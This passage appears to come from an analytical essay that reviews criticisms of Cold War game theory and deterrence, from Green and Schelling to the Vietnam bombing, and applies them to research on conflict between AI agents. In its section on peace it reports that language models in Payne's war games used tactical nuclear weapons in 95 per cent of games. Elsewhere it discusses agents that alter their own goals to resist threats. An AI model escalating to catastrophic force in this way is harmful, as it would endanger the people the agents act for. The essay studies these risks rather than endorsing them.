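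Green found the same weakness in game theory, which needs a numerical value for every outcome. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who founded the theory, had shown that such values were possible in principle, but Green saw no reason to think anyone could find them for national survival. He also thought the numbers hid moral choices. If an analyst counts only the aims that deterrence serves, deterrence comes out as the rational policy, and readers may mistake this for a scientific finding. He feared that such false expertise would shut citizens out of a debate they could join.

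In the game of Chicken, the retaliation risk needed to deter a driver depends heavily on the assumed loss from a crash. If each driver loses 10 in a crash, a risk of about 9 per cent is enough. If each loses 2, the threshold is 33 per cent, and if each loses 100, it is about 1 per cent. Nobody can measure which loss is right for a nuclear war.

The best reply is that some conclusions hold whatever the numbers are. The worse a disaster is, the smaller the risk of it needed to deter, and this is always true. Writing the payoffs down also lets readers substitute their own. Schelling recalled using a few small payoff tables to show how American and Soviet attitudes to a weapon might differ. The journal's editor made him remove them so as not to intimidate readers. Schelling thought readers understood the tortured verbal description that replaced them less well. This reply answers the complaint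 about arithmetic better than the moral one, because a payoff table for two governments leaves out everyone else their war would kill, unless one of the governments cares about them.

### Schelling's own doubts

Anatol Rapoport, a mathematical biologist and game theorist, attacked the strategists in *Strategy and Conscience* (1964). Schelling reviewed the book and, as Wilson recounts, reduced it to two claims: that strategic thinking is bad and that game theory is to blame. Schelling rejected the first claim and wrote that the second was "not a bad guess" but was wrong.

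Schelling was cautious about formal theory from the start. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, he assumed rational behaviour because it helped him build a theory, but warned that the results might be a caricature. In a later chapter, quoted at length in Field's *Schelling, von Neumann, and the Event that Didn't Occur* (2014), he argued that nobody can derive the principles of successful play by deduction alone, and that how well rational players can do is partly a matter for experiment. By 1980, he thought he had been mistaken to hope that game theorists would turn to practical problems, since most had stayed with the mathematics.

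Green doubted that Schelling's experiments could show how rival governments would behave. In one of them, two people separately divided $100 into two piles and kept the money only if their divisions matched. Most chose an even split, and Schelling suggested that rival governments might find equally obvious stopping places without talking. Green replied that the volunteers shared a culture, had little at stake and felt no hostility. The psychologist Morton Deutsch had provoked something like real hostility in similar experiments and reached the opposite conclusion to Schelling's.

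Several scholars agree with Schelling that game theory had little influence on nuclear strategy. The game theorist Barry O'Neill calls its supposed influence a "myth", and Field found it hard to trace Schelling's own influence on the strategic debates of the 1950s. This defence is less useful to researchers on AI conflict, who rely on formal game theory much more than Schelling did. Clifton's agenda uses payoff matrices and equilibria throughout, so objections to game theory can apply to it even if they did not apply to the RAND strategists.

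### Bombing as a signal

Fred Kaplan gave the best-known account of strategic theory doing harm. In a 2005 article, whose opening appears in History News Network's *Nobel laureate Thomas Schelling's little-known role in the Vietnam War*, he argued that Schelling played a crucial part in the strategies of "controlled escalation" and "punitive bombing" that drew the United States into Vietnam.

*Some Like it Cold* (Sent 2006) draws on Kaplan's earlier book and other histories to retell how Schelling was consulted about bombing North Vietnam. John McNaughton, an old friend of Schelling's, had taken a Pentagon post that Schelling had declined. When the Johnson administration wanted to increase pressure on North Vietnam, McNaughton asked Schelling what kind of bombing would send the right signals. Schelling thought that a campaign should last no more than a few weeks, but he could not plausibly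 answer the most basic questions. The bombing campaign, Operation Rolling Thunder, began in March 1965 and lasted until the autumn of 1968.

The bombing of North Vietnam was a compellent threat, with the weaknesses Schelling described in such threats. It was meant to break the country's will, wreck its industry and stop supplies moving south, so Hanoi could not easily tell which concession would end it. In May 1965, the United States stopped bombing for five days. According to *When Narratives Clash* (Cooper, 2017), Secretary of State Dean Rusk later compared the pause to a telephone call that Hanoi had failed to answer. Townsend Hoopes, a Defense Department official, remarked that Rusk had not explained why the United States didn't wait a little longer for a reply.

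Historians disagree about how much of this to blame on Schelling. Military Strategy Magazine's *On Schelling and the Fallacy of Positive Doctrines* notes that his biographer, Robert Dodge, strongly disputes Kaplan's account, and that Schelling denied directly influencing policy. A blogger at Lawyers, Guns & Money (2005) also thought critics exaggerated his part in the war. Even in Kaplan's version, McNaughton got no usable plan from Schelling. The story is better evidence that officials wanted a theory of signalling than that they used the theory to design the campaign.

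It is also unclear what Rolling Thunder's failure proved about compellence. Clodfelter's 1987 dissertation, *Air Power and Limited War*, found that the bombing did little for Johnson's goal of an independent, non-communist South Vietnam, partly because of the political limits he put on it. A defender of the theory could say that nobody had tried it properly. Schelling's explanation was that the Americans had wanted to show the Viet Cong that they could tolerate more pain, "but they weren't rational".

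In game theory, a target that defies a threat need not be irrational. In Clifton's threat game, the target loses 5 by giving in and 10 by suffering the punishment. If it would instead lose 12 by giving in, a rational target refuses even when it is certain of the punishment. North Vietnam's leaders may have cared more about the outcome than American planners assumed. An analyst who calls every such target irrational can never find out that the assumed payoffs were wrong.

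### A narrow idea of reason

Historians including Paul Erickson and Sonja Amadae have argued that Cold War thinkers mistook a narrow notion of rationality for reason itself. Wilson describes this notion as "an algorithm for private advantage" and traces its spread from military research into economics, psychology and evolutionary biology.

Field showed how game theory could lead to support for a nuclear first strike. Von Neumann saw the standoff as a Prisoner's Dilemma played only once, in which attacking was the best choice whatever the other side did, so he favoured attacking at once. Many others in Washington also wanted a first strike, and Presidents Truman and Eisenhower both seriously considered one before deciding against it.

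Field also found deterrence hard to explain. A government that has already lost its cities gains nothing by destroying the enemy's, so its threat to retaliate fails Selten's test of credibility. Field concluded that deterrence worked because each side acted in ways that pure self-interest could not justify and expected the other to do the same.

One answer is that von Neumann picked the wrong game. In Schelling's 1958 model, peace is each side's best outcome and neither attacks unless it is afraid. Payoffs can also include concern for other people, so the mathematics doesn't require selfishness. But then researchers can't tell from the theory which game the players are in, and have to observe them to find out. Field therefore thought that a science of deterrence must rest on observations of human behaviour. This is a problem for applying its lessons to artificial agents, because an agent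 that fitted von Neumann's assumptions better than Truman did might lack whatever held Truman back.

### One case of peace

In 1960, the novelist C. P. Snow wrote that unless the nuclear powers drastically cut their arsenals, nuclear war within the decade was a "mathematical certainty". Schelling (2005) quoted this forecast in his Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, after sixty years in which nobody had used a nuclear weapon in war. He called that record a stunning achievement or, failing that, "stunning good fortune".

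The record cannot settle which it was. If the risk of nuclear war had been 1 per cent a year, the chance of sixty peaceful years would still have been 55 per cent, compared with 94 per cent if the risk had been 0.1 per cent. Sixty years of peace therefore favour the lower risk by less than two to one. They do count heavily against Snow, because a 90 per cent risk of war in each decade would have left a one-in-a-million chance of six peaceful decades.

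Even if the risk of nuclear war was low during the Cold War, the fact that none occurred doesn't establish why. Henry Kissinger observed that deterrence can only be tested by events that don't happen, and that nobody can show why something did not happen. Zagare (2017) argued in *Explaining the Long Peace* that von Neumann and Schelling had both explained the peace wrongly.

Researchers can get round part of the problem by studying smaller events, such as crises, false alarms and war games. In 1961, Schelling ran large simulations of a crisis over Berlin for the Pentagon, with Kissinger and McNaughton among the players. According to Sent, Schelling wrote provocative scenarios but could not get a war started, and neither side would seriously consider using nuclear weapons. In 95 per cent of Payne's games between language models, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons. The rules were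 so different that the contrast is only suggestive, but it is a reason not to assume that machines will be as restrained as the officials who played in 1961.

AI researchers have one advantage here, because they can simulate the same crisis thousands of times. But advanced artificial agents have never fought a war or kept a long peace with each other, so researchers have no such history to check the results against.

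### The agenda's own warning

Clifton anticipated some of these objections in the agenda. Clifton cited Kaplan on the harm that idealised models can do, and warned that research on commitment in particular might make compellent threats more effective and more likely.

For example, in his threat game, a threatener that learns to bind itself can make the target give in, but the target loses nothing if it first commits to refusing. Discovering how to commit therefore helps whichever side uses the discovery sooner, and publishing it makes it available to both.

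Clifton proposed studying these dangers themselves. He wanted to know whether and how formal work had influenced real decisions in the past, and suggested studying game theory in the Cold War, cryptography in computer security and the mathematical verification of software. He also wanted experiments on how people respond to commitments by machines, since people often depart from what game theory recommends.

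Clifton also used the law to ask how much worse or better off societies would be if people could commit themselves to anything at all. Courts enforce contracts, which seems to have helped people trade and cooperate, but the law generally doesn't let someone who makes a threat ask to be locked up if he fails to carry it out. It may likewise be possible to build tools that secure promises and not threats, although agents that disagree about the baseline will also disagree about which commitments are threats.

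One argument for continuing the research is that commitment prevents wars as well as causing them. Clifton cited an experiment in which people playing a war game fought much more often when they could not enforce their commitments. Another argument is that threateners have their own reasons to learn about commitment, whether or not anyone studies the defences. Even if both arguments are right, the harms could still arrive before the benefits.

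### Three disputed assumptions

DiGiovanni's model for the Center on Long-Term Risk drops the assumption that agents reach an equilibrium. One of Clifton's proposals shows how much can depend on that assumption. To prevent clashing threats, each agent could commit to carrying out its threat only if the other refuses a particular split. An agent will accept this only if the split is better than what it expects from the original contest, and Clifton suggested estimating the value of the contest from the equilibrium in which both agents choose at random.

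In the earlier version of Chicken, that equilibrium is worth −0.1 to each driver, so both prefer a compromise worth 0. But if each is as overconfident as the drivers who threw out their steering wheels, both reject the compromise and crash. Clifton acknowledged that the scheme could fail if the agents' estimates differed even slightly.

Supporters of the equilibrium assumption can argue that it gives analysts something definite to compare with behaviour, and that agents who meet repeatedly may learn to predict each other. But Sent points to the folk theorem, which shows that repeated games can have a great many equilibria, so two agents may be playing strategies from different equilibria.

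**Agents maximise expected utility.** DiGiovanni doesn't assume this either, and Clifton had already warned that AI systems, or the people who operate them, might follow a mix of rules of thumb that no utility function captures. Suppose an agent always picks the action whose worst result is least bad. In Chicken, it always swerves, because the worst result of swerving is −1 and the worst result of driving on is −10. A rival that knows this can drive straight on every time. Any possibility of retaliation deters such an agent, however small, so the 9 per cent threshold doesn't apply to it.

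Decision theorists reply that an agent with inconsistent preferences can lose money by willingly accepting each trade in a series, so competition might eliminate such agents. Schelling's more modest defence was that knowing what a rational player would do gives an analyst a benchmark for what players really do. But this benchmark requires payoffs, which are hard to assign to a language model whose decision to launch missiles depends on the language of the prompt.

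**Game theory assumes that goals are fixed before bargaining begins.** Green objected in 1964 that in real politics "expectations modify values, and values modify expectations", so nobody knows the payoffs until the game is over. He was writing about governments, which change their aims slowly, but an artificial agent might change its aims deliberately. DiGiovanni counts a change of values as a kind of commitment, and Clifton described an agent that chooses its utility function before it meets anyone, based on the threats each candidate function would attract.

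Game theorists can model an agent that changes its own goals by adding an earlier move to the game, in which the agent's original goals determine which new goals it picks. The usual methods then apply to both stages. This approach doesn't work when a developer retrains the agent for unrelated reasons, or when training on new tasks unintentionally shifts its goals, because no player chose the new payoffs to gain an advantage.

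### Talking about an arms race

Since the 1960s, critics have charged that game theory helped worsen the nuclear arms race. Similarly, if researchers on AI conflict describe states and companies as players in a contest of deterrence, with first strikes and closing windows of opportunity, those states and companies may start to behave that way. Clifton recognized this risk when he asked how to concentrate or spread AI capabilities without feeding an arms race.

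Defenders of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction answer that governments would threaten each other's projects whether or not anyone wrote about it, because the incentive would still exist. A government that has never thought about false alarms is also more likely to act on one. The language of strategy can also favour restraint. Field points out that in the 1950s Schelling's arguments supported deterrence over the first strike that some people wanted.

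How well this answer works depends on the game. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever it believes about the other, so talk changes little. In a Stag Hunt, the result depends on what each side expects the other to do. With the payoffs given earlier, a hunter should cooperate if the other is more than 50 per cent likely to do so. Suppose each hunter puts that chance at 60 per cent, then lowers it to 40 after experts announce that everyone is in a race. Both now defect, although their payoffs have not changed. Writers on an AI race should therefore say which game they think it is, and what evidence they have that the players would rather win than see everyone stop.

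### Diagnosis and prediction

Gartzke's objection that bargaining theory cannot predict which disputes will end in war applies to AI conflict as well. The theory is more useful for identifying what prevents a settlement. When two agents fall into a costly dispute, their developers can ask whether either agent hid its strength, whether a promise by either would have bound its successors, and whether both expected the same outcome from a fight, since each problem calls for a different fix.

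*On Schelling and the Fallacy of Positive Doctrines* objects even to asking why a strategy failed, because the question presumes that the strategy should have worked. This is a real danger if the search for a missing condition never ends. Developers can reduce it by deciding beforehand what would count against the theory. If two agents could verify each other's strength, bind their successors and agree on the odds of winning, and did not value fighting for its own sake, but still fought over something they could have shared, then Fearon's account has missed a cause. A forecaster who predicts that transparent agents will keep the peace, then explains a war between them by saying that they weren't rational, has learned nothing from the failed prediction.
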